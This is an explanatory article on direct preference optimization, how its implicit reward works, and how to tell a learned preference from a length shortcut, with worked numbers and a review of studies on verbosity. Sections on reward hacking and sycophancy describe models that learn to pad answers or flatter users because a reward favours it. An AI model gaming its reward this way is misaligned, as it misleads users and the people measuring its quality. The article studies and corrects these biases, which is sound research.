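# Telling a learned preference from a length shortcut after direct preference optimization

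## How DPO learns from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of them labeled better. Training raises the probability the model gives the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the usual way to fit a chatbot to people's preferences.

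The label records which answer won, but not why. If the better answers in a dataset are more accurate and also, on average, longer, a model can reduce its training loss by becoming more accurate, wordier, or both. The metrics that developers usually watch during DPO can look the same in all these cases because of how the method scores an answer.

### The probability of an answer, and the model DPO starts from

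A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. An answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying. In this example, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting tokens in preference training, masks them when it computes the loss.

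DPO usually starts from a model that has been pretrained to continue text from a large corpus and then trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers to example prompts. The resulting model already answers in the expected format, has habits of tone and length, and gives some probability to any answer. DPO trains this model and uses a frozen copy of it, the reference model, as the baseline for measuring how the probabilities change. The copy need not stay in memory. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes runs that compute the reference values for all pairs once, before the first update.

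Reward in DPO therefore measures only departure from the SFT model. If SFT has already made a model wordy, that wordiness adds nothing to the reward when DPO training starts.

### A reward without a reward model

In the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, annotators compare answers sampled from the SFT model. Developers then train a separate reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to give preferred answers higher numbers. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples new answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and updates the language model toward high scores while penalizing drift from the reference model. DPO skips the reward model and the new sampling, and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs. The textbook *Foundations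 of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this makes the procedure resemble supervised learning.

A short piece of algebra makes this possible. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, under which annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reinforcement learning stage maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities lie from the reference model's. For any reward, that problem has an exact solution. With p for the model's probabilities, x for the prompt and y for an answer, it reads:

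p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log[ p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is the implicit reward, which needs only the trained model and the reference model:

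R(x, y) = β · log[ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

The DPO loss for one pair, with y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, is then:

loss = −log σ( R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) )

Training minimizes the average of this quantity over all pairs. This is the same logistic loss that would fit a separate reward model, with the language model used in its place. The penalty on drift now enters through the reference model in the denominator, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, instead of appearing as a separate term. Because of the cancellation, the pairs determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so comparing the implicit rewards of answers to two different prompts is not very informative.

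### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio log(p/p_ref) is +4 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one. The trained model is then about 55 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and about one four-hundredth as likely to give the rejected one. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of +4 is an average rise in probability of only about 2 percent per token.

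The implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6, so the reward margin, which is the difference between them, is 1. When the model is treated as a reward model, the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the chosen answer is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. A gradient descent step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of 1 − σ(1), about 0.27, times a constant factor of β. The weight is largest for pairs in which the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

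| Situation | β | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Reward margin | σ(margin) | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The example above | 0.1 | +4 | −6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Both answers less probable | 0.1 | −20 | −30 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Wrong order | 0.1 | −6 | +4 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
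| Same log-ratios, larger β | 0.5 | +4 | −6 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so if both answers lose probability but the difference is the same as in the worked example, the loss is the same too. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to produce the chosen answer. The lost probability moves to other answers, and the loss does not determine which ones.

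At β = 0.5, the same movement away from the reference model leaves almost no gradient from the pair, while at β = 0.1 moving further would still reduce the loss substantially. To reach a margin of 1, the log-ratios must differ by 10 when β is 0.1 and by 100 when β is 0.01, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the SFT model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tries values between 0.01 and 0.3 for standard DPO on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The learning rate also affects how far the model moves in a run of finite length, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) varies β and the learning rate together.

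Some pipelines report β = 5, but they use a variant of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. In this variant, β = 5 is equivalent to β = 0.1 in the standard loss for a 50-token answer and to β = 0.01 for a 500-token answer, so the higher value doesn't mean the model is held much closer to the reference model.

### What reward margin and reward accuracy measure

A DPO run usually reports two statistics. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, averaged over pairs. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which this difference is positive, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5. Both should rise if training works at all, and they depend only on the final score of each answer.

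*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model to show why the final score cannot distinguish a learned preference from a length shortcut. In this model, the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, up to a normalizing constant. The margin then splits exactly into a part from features that the preference depends on, such as correctness, and a part from features that only correlate with the label, such as length. In the worked example, the margin of 1 could consist of 0.9 from correctness and 0.1 from length, or the reverse, and the loss and gradient weight would be the same. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset does not help, because length predicts the label there too. The margin does not split this neatly in real networks, but the argument about the loss still holds because the loss depends only on the margin in any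 network.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference data with higher reward accuracy led to worse benchmark results. They started from a dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, in which many models had written the answers and a model judge had ranked them. They then had just two models rewrite all the answers, with the larger model's answer always the chosen one. Averaged over several trained models and settings, reward accuracy was about 27 percent higher with the two-model data. But OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 benchmark points on average from the original data and lost 0.14 from the two-model versions.

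Models trained on pairs from a large and a small model gained less on the benchmarks than models trained on pairs from a mixed pool. They should have gained more if their pairs were easier to order because the answers differed more in real quality. Curci and colleagues attribute the gap to stylistic differences between the two models, which the section on what preference data teach discusses.

### Where the pairs come from

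People supplied most of the labels in the original DPO experiments. Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and a set of 170,000 dialogues in which people had marked the better of two replies. Human labels are slow to collect, and open projects have largely moved to labels generated by models.

Developers often use a model to judge the answers. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from 2024, collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a range of strong models and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes this process and estimates that the scoring cost about $10,000.

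Geng and colleagues then removed the judge. They took every chosen answer from a three-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, assuming the larger model had usually written the better answer. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, although neither of the models that wrote the answers was better than the model being trained.

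DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues defined the better answer as the one with more bold section headings. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 such sections per answer. SFT on answers with three sections lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs with three sections in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and using three sections in both answers left it at about 6. No training answer had more than three sections, so the model had extrapolated in the direction in which the pairs differed. This extrapolation is useful when the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in quality.

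DPO is still in regular use in open pipelines, where developers publish the data and code along with the model. The best documented of these produced Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In that pipeline, DPO comes after SFT and before a final stage of reinforcement learning in which programs or model judges score the answers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). For the 32-billion-parameter chat model, DPO raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 74.4 to 86.6, and the score on a length-controlled chat benchmark from 42.2 to 69.7. But the safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

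Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the pairs for the 7-billion-parameter version include 125,000 in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, 125,000 ranked by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 drawn from longer conversations. The judged pairs worked poorly at first. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the models writing the answers had all become too good, leaving little contrast within a pair. Performance improved once they always included weak models in the pool and took the worst answer as the rejected one. In a development run, the benchmark average was 57.6 with size-based pairs alone, 57.4 with judged pairs alone, and 60.4 with both. Curci and colleagues, by contrast, got poor results from size-based pairs, and differences in the models trained and in the prompts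 may explain the discrepancy. Ettinger and colleagues also capped the length difference within chat pairs, because models trained on unfiltered pairs grew much more verbose.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on reasoning pairs from the Olmo 3 project for Instella-MoE, another open model. It reports that a naive run converged but left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, and that the problem persisted until the team switched off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network.

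### What lies inside the network

The DPO loss constrains the probabilities of answers, and many different internal changes could produce the same probabilities. To find out which change took place, researchers look inside the model. They study its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, as well as its weights, which are set in training and then stay fixed. Most language models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. For each token, the network carries a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and every layer reads this list and adds its own results to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its final version determines the probabilities for the next token. A neuron is a single unit within a layer that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and contributes to the stream in proportion to the result. One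 can also treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line through that space, and the point's position along the line gives one number. That number may track a property of the text, such as the length of the answer so far, even where no single neuron does.

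## What separates a learned preference from a shortcut

To show that DPO taught a model to prefer long answers, one has to vary an answer's length while holding its other properties fixed, and find that the implicit reward changes. A direction that tracks length in the model's activations isn't enough evidence, because the model may need some record of how much it has written to finish an answer properly.

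An intended feature is a property that the designers want the model to prefer in an answer, such as correctness. A shortcut feature predicts the preference label in the training pairs, but the designers don't want the model to prefer answers for having it. A model has learned the intended preference to the extent that its reward margin changes when an intended feature changes and stays the same when only shortcut features change. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what the margin would be if someone edited one property of an answer and left the rest alone.

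Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, made such edits for grade-school math problems. For each problem they collected an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each of five reward models (separate scoring models, which DPO doesn't use) scored a correct solution above the incorrect one. If wordiness makes no difference, this rate is the same for the short and wordy correct solutions. The oldest model did no better than chance with the short correct solutions but picked the wordy ones at a high rate, so testing it only on wordy solutions would have suggested it had some skill at math. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored correct solutions lower when they were wordy.

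### The invariance assumption

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) state the condition formally in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They divide each answer's features into causal features, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious features, which merely correlate with the label. These correspond to intended and shortcut features. Their invariance assumption is that changing an answer's spurious features while holding its causal features fixed does not change people's preferences. In their simplified model, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, this implies that the correct weight on every spurious feature is zero.

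Almost any model trained with DPO will rely on shortcut features a little, for reasons given in the section on preference data, so the useful question is how much. Suppose that in model A, being correct adds 0.9 to an answer's implicit reward and every 100 extra tokens add 0.1, while in model B, being correct adds 0.1 and every 100 extra tokens add 0.9.

| Pair | Margin in model A | Margin in model B |
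|---|---|---|
| Correct answer over a wrong one that is 100 tokens shorter | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answer over a wrong one of the same length | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Correct answer over a wrong one that is 100 tokens longer | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Correct answer with 100 tokens of padding over the same answer without it | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the chosen answer in every training pair is the correct one and is also 100 tokens longer, models A and B have the same loss. But model A scores a wrong answer above a correct one only if the wrong answer is more than 900 tokens longer, while 12 extra tokens are enough for model B. Both models use the shortcut, and the number of extra tokens needed to outweigh a mistake is a reasonable measure of how much each relies on it.

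The invariance assumption describes the preference that the designers mean to teach, and the votes they collected may not match it. Moya and colleagues say that spurious features can come from annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers at equal quality, and such annotators violate the assumption. They explain that a feature counts as spurious because the designers don't want it to govern the model's behavior, even if it influences annotators.

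Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, similarly stipulate for reward models that the reward matching human intent depends only on features that generalize, so lengthening an answer or changing its tone should not change it. They add that a model that relied on a shortcut will rank far fewer new pairs correctly when the shortcut no longer goes with the chosen answer, even though the generalizable features are distributed as they were in training.

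### Wrong labels and wrong generalization

The term "shortcut learning" comes from supervised learning, and the usual reference is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020). A typical case is an image classifier that recognizes objects by their backgrounds. The term describes the rule a model ends up with but not how the model learned it, and a model can learn such a rule from preference data in two quite different ways.

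Annotators may have consistently marked padded answers as better. In that case, the labels are wrong by the designers' standard, but a model that prefers padding has fitted its data correctly. This is misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want.

A model can learn a shortcut even when every label is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an undesired goal despite a correct specification, performing well in training and badly in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The equivalent for DPO is a dataset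 in which annotators always chose the more accurate answer, and that answer was usually longer.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a small simulation of a length shortcut. A hidden variable affects both the quality of an answer's content and its length, but the simulated preference depends only on content, plus noise. The reward model receives a noisy measurement of content and an exact measurement of length. It puts weight on length because length carries some information about content that the noisy measurement misses. Adding words without changing the content then raises the reward in proportion to the number of words added.

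Conflict pairs, in which the better answer is the shorter one, show whether a length bias came from the labels or from how the model generalized. If annotators prefer the longer answer in these pairs, the labels are at fault. If they prefer the shorter one but the trained model still gives the longer one a higher implicit reward, the labels were fine and the model generalized badly. Relabeling the original pairs would not help a model that misgeneralized, because those labels were already right. It needs training pairs in which the more accurate answer is the shorter one. Both problems can occur with the same dataset.

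Fein and colleagues use the related term "reward hacking" for cases where optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. Ye and colleagues treat shortcuts as the underlying problem, because a language model learns to produce verbosity or flattery when it is trained against a reward model that has learned to favor them. A shortcut can exist without reward hacking. Model B, for example, would do no harm if people only used it to score pairs that look like its training data. In DPO, the model that carries the implicit reward also writes the answers, which changes how Goodhart's law applies, as a later section discusses.

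Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, is a shortcut feature like length. A model can acquire it because annotators reward flattery directly or because flattery accompanies good answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) deliberately creates the second situation by adding a sycophantic opening phrase to 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in a standard dataset, without changing the labels. If the two insertions are independent, the answer with the phrase is the chosen one in about 94 percent of the pairs where only one answer has it.

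Length and sycophancy are also correlated, but the direction of the correlation depends on the prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that longer answers scored as more sycophantic overall (a rank correlation of 0.18 over 1,200 answers). The correlation reached 0.55 in one category of prompts and was negative in another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. We therefore can't assume that removing a length preference will also reduce sycophancy.

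### Length that carries information

Someone who asks how to replace a car's brake pads needs every step, so a model should prefer the full answer to a shorter one that leaves out two steps. The definition therefore separates two edits that both shorten the answer. Removing a step should lower the implicit reward, but removing surplus words while keeping every step should not.

*Cliff* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, makes the same distinction. Its method rewards the part of a solution that precedes the first mistake, so a model could in principle earn more reward by lengthening that part. The paper counts this as hacking only if the added tokens are padding or repetition. If they are real reasoning that advances the solution, the reward is working as intended. The form of the reward doesn't distinguish these cases, so a judge has to read the text.

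*DynaCF* (2026) describes an automated procedure for what ought to be the easy case, an answer padded with repetition. When the chosen answer is substantially longer than the rejected one, the procedure cuts redundant text, repeated explanations, summaries and filler from it, then measures how much the reward falls. It discards an edit if too little of the original wording survives or, in some domains, if any numbers are missing. If no usable edit is left, the pair keeps its normal weight in training. These checks are sensible, but they only roughly ensure that the content stays the same. The choice of what to cut is also debatable, because many readers like a summary at the end of a long answer even though it repeats what came before.

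The same question arises with the wordy math solutions of Fein and colleagues. They want length to make no difference once correctness is fixed, so that a wrong answer never wins just because it is longer. They do not aim for a reward that ignores length everywhere. Their goal works for grade-school math, where the answer is either right or wrong. But a child learning arithmetic might get more from the 477-word version, and a teacher who preferred it would not be making a mistake.

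*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tries to separate information from mere length. According to the summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), it splits an answer's chance of winning a comparison into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. Information mass is based on conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is given its context. The 2024 paper concludes that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass. This would explain why judges don't favor an answer that repeats one sentence ten times, since the repetitions are predictable. But the preference may not be a good one, because an irrelevant anecdote is also hard to predict from the question and so should add information mass without helping the person who asked.

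A small result shows how a learned preference and a length effect can occur together. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applied DPO to a model that answers questions about images. The trained model's answers were 2.2 words longer on average, and longer answers tended to score higher on overlap with the expected content (a correlation of 0.50). But the score per word also rose slightly, from 0.076 to 0.079, and the model had the highest accuracy of those compared on a benchmark of short answers, where extra words can't help. DPO seems to have made a real improvement that also takes more words. The short-answer benchmark is the better evidence for this because the gain per word is so small.

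Lamparth and colleagues argue that part of the correlation between reward and length is generally legitimate. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. Length usually isn't spurious by this definition, they say, because a longer answer can be better simply by being more comprehensive. Length also affects quality indirectly, through hedging, sycophancy and other habits that vary with it. Their definition therefore counts length as a feature that matters, although some of its effect is unwanted. They call this conservative because their method may miss a case in which correcting another bias pushes the model toward length, but is less likely to find fault with a correction that worked.

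If Lamparth and colleagues are right, a developer who pushes the correlation between reward and length to zero has overcorrected. Their experiment shows that the risk is real, although it used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model instead of DPO. They trained a three-billion-parameter model and penalized each token. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. The shorter length may not explain the lost accuracy, because the answers also became more confident, and Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty diverted the training toward confident wording. The newer reward models that gave wordy solutions lower scores were likewise trained on data that their developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity.

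*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between reward and length over 4,000 answers and argued that length should not be the only thing that determines helpfulness, which leaves room for it to be one factor. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) adds that a model that matches expert answers may still have a reward that correlates with length, because nothing about expert answers makes length irrelevant. The shortcut is therefore the reward an answer gets for its length after accounting for what the extra words say. A correlation between reward and length does not show how large that part is.

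### Annotators who really do like longer answers

Suppose the annotators sincerely prefer longer answers, even when the extra words add nothing. One could call this a labeling error, or say that the annotators know what they like and the model should provide it.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that the votes cannot show whether long answers are truly better or the annotators share a bias toward them. They give each annotator a number for how strongly that person leans toward answers with some attribute, such as being long, and add it to the implicit reward when fitting the votes. The votes determine the differences between annotators' leanings but not their average. Lowering every annotator's leaning by the same amount and adding that amount to the true reward for long answers leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

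Two teams could fit the same votes equally well and still train models that behave very differently, depending on how much of the preference for length they attribute to the reward rather than to the annotators' leanings. Moving an amount c from the leanings into the reward multiplies the odds that the model gives the long version of an answer, rather than an otherwise identical short one, by e^(c/β). At β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, that is a factor of about 150.

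Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 identified annotators made about 31,000 judgments. Answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as the alternative won about 73 percent of the time. After ordinary DPO, average answer length rose from 289 to 385 tokens for a half-billion-parameter model and from 310 to 378 for an eight-billion-parameter model. Adjusting for annotators' leanings cut the increase by about half. It is unclear whether that is the right amount. They note that length has no natural target, since a longer answer is sometimes better, and by default their method uses the reference model's habits as the baseline. They describe the choice of baseline as normative and recommend involving the people it affects.

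Whether a learned preference counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Length is an intended feature if a company wants its chatbot to please annotators who prefer longer answers, but if it wants accurate help in as few words as possible, some of the same labels are wrong. The counterfactual test can measure how much a model's reward depends on length, but someone has to decide beforehand which features the model should respond to.

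### Whether a preference is anything more than behavior

Models A and B have identical margins on every pair they trained on, so a skeptic may ask what it means to say that only model A learned to prefer correct answers. The skeptic sees a language model as a function from prompts to probabilities. It has no preferences apart from its behavior, and calling a preference "genuine" only adds praise to a description of its outputs.

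The skeptic is right that the training pairs can't show whether a model learned the intended preference or a length shortcut. But models A and B behave differently on the conflict pairs in the table, and they would also differ in ordinary use when people asked questions whose best answers are short. The claim that A learned the intended preference is about its behavior on a wider range of inputs than the training set, and anyone can check it by trying some of those inputs. It doesn't depend on whether the model has anything like a human preference.

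The range of inputs has to be wide, and checking only which answer scores higher isn't enough. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every possible pair of answers in the same order and still produce different language models, because training responds to the size of the rewards as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the worked example from the first section, the trained model was about 55 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer. Doubling the log-ratios would raise that figure to about 3,000 without changing the order or the reward accuracy.

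Two models might agree on every input that anyone has tried, while one computes something about correctness and the other computes something that happens to track it. This internal difference supports different predictions about how the models will behave on new inputs, after further training, or when someone removes a direction from their activations, and researchers can test these predictions. But if two models had the same reference model and gave the same probabilities for every possible input, their reward margins would be the same everywhere. By the definition used here, they would have learned the same preference, whatever went on inside them.

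The reward margin also misses some of what users would call a preference. If supervised fine-tuning made a model wordy and DPO left it just as wordy, its margin shows no preference for length, but its users may reasonably say it prefers long answers. Finding that habit requires looking at the model's outputs as well as its reward margin.

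## How DPO lengthens answers, and changes to its loss

Preference training lengthened answers before DPO existed. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect in the older pipeline, where a separate reward model scores the answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on open-ended questions with human labels, from 203 to 257 on technical questions labeled by forum upvotes, and from 59 to 94 in dialogues where one answer of each pair came from a prompt designed to make it worse.

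The reward rose too. To measure how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins, which longer answers can't explain, made up 53 percent of the total for the technical questions, 27 percent for the dialogues and only 2 percent for the open-ended questions. The 2 percent figure is shaky, because training had lengthened the answers so much that few bins held answers from both models. In a run with a stronger penalty on drift from the reference model, the share was 15 percent. The problem came mainly from the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72 within a batch of answers.

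Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content and gave the highest score to answers of a chosen target length. Simulated judges preferred this model to the SFT model 56 percent of the time on the open-ended questions and 64 percent on the dialogues, compared with 58 and 63 percent for the model trained with the learned reward. But taking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model won only 48 percent of the time on the questions and 52 percent on the dialogues, so extra words don't explain the whole result. They suspect that the penalty on drift ruled out repetitive padding and forced the model to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53 and 51 percent.

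### Answers twice as long

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that DPO would have the same problem with length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on the dialogues and Reddit summaries from the original DPO experiments, using Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

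| Dataset | Chosen, mean tokens | Rejected, mean tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | about 74 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | about 14 |

After DPO, the models' answers to 256 held-out prompts were on average about twice as long as the answers in the data, and many had lengths well outside the range of the training answers. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers, which is consistent with length growing with distance from the reference model.

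Park and colleagues also followed one dialogue run (β = 0.1) through two passes over the data. Within the first tenth of the first pass, the model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate peaked at about the same time. GPT-4 judged the win rate by comparing the model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. Length and divergence from the reference model kept rising for the rest of the run, but the win rate did not improve again. Rafailov and colleagues had already noticed that DPO on these dialogues does best within a few hundred steps, which Park and colleagues attribute to length.

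The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variance on answers that the trained models wrote themselves. A developer who looked for a length bias only among the training pairs would have missed it. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO extrapolates a slight tendency, learned from answers of ordinary length, to lengths for which the model has no data.

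Newer models lengthen their answers less dramatically, by about a fifth to a third in the ordinary DPO runs of Ferrara and colleagues.

### A sum over tokens

The implicit reward of an answer sums one log-ratio per token, so a longer answer has more terms. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, making each token about 1 percent more likely. The total log-probability of a 300-token chosen answer rises by 3, and that of a 100-token rejected answer rises by 1. At β = 0.1 the reward margin is 0.2, and the loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.60, even though every token in both answers got the same increase.

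If the chosen answer is the shorter of the two, the same change gives a margin of −0.2 and raises the loss. A small uniform gain per token therefore lowers the average loss only if the chosen answers are longer on average, and the benefit is proportional to the average gap. So the sum over tokens doesn't create a length bias from balanced data, but it lets a model lower its loss by exploiting any gap in length. The effect is easy to miss because other differences between answers can hide it. With a gain of 0.01 per token and β = 0.1, an answer 100 tokens longer gets an extra reward of only 0.1. This may be why Park and colleagues saw so little correlation with length in the training data.

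A model can produce a nearly uniform gain by becoming less likely to stop. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of ending its answer at each token, so that answers average 100 tokens, and DPO lowers that chance to 0.5 percent. The average length doubles. Each token that continues an answer becomes about 0.5 percent more likely, while the end-of-answer marker becomes half as likely. For the pair above, the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 0.81 and that of the rejected answer falls by 0.19, so the margin is 0.1. Real models don't stop at random, but the example shows that small changes in token probabilities can make answers much longer.

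*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers another explanation, based on the fact that longer answers usually have lower total probability. It argues that when the chosen answer is longer, DPO mostly raises that answer's probability, but when the chosen answer is shorter, DPO mostly lowers the probability of the longer rejected one. On this account, the model becomes more verbose because training makes preferred long answers more likely without doing the same for preferred short ones. The argument depends on writing the loss as a function of probabilities. As a function of log-probabilities, the loss pushes equally hard on both answers, so the asymmetry should be weaker in practice than the argument suggests.

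Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how much length differences matter by training a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, separately on two subsets of UltraFeedback. Each subset had 27,000 pairs, and the chosen answer was longer in one subset and shorter in the other. UltraFeedback is a public set of about 61,000 pairs, with answers from language models and labels from a GPT model. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks covering math, instruction following, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. The SFT model averaged 49.7.

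| Training pairs | DPO | DPO with Lu and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

Training on the pairs with shorter chosen answers cut the model's score on the instruction-following benchmark from 37 to 6. Lu and colleagues say that DPO underestimates the reward of a good short answer and so learns nothing useful from it. A more specific cause may be that DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. When the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 300, lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.01 lowers their totals by 1 and 3, and with β = 0.1 the margin is again 0.2. A model can therefore lower its loss on these pairs by making all the training text less likely, which moves probability toward text that isn't in the data. The subsets may also differ in ways other than length,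 but a corrected loss did much better on the same pairs, which suggests that most of the damage came from the loss.

### Subtracting a penalty for each token

Park and colleagues derived a correction by repeating the algebra that leads to DPO with a length penalty added at the start. They replaced the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the penalty per token. The best model is then:

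p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward that drives the annotators' choices gives the implicit reward R(x, y) plus α|y|, and a term that depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) = R(x, y) + α|y| + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the last term and gives the length-regularized loss, R-DPO:

loss = −log σ( R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) + α(|y_c| − |y_r|) )

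If the chosen answer is longer, the added term attributes part of the annotators' preference to length, so the model needs a smaller reward margin to explain the label. At α = 0.01, the value Park and colleagues used for the dialogues, the term adds 2 to the margin when the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one. This lowers the weight on that pair's gradient at the beginning of training from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen answer was also the shorter one.

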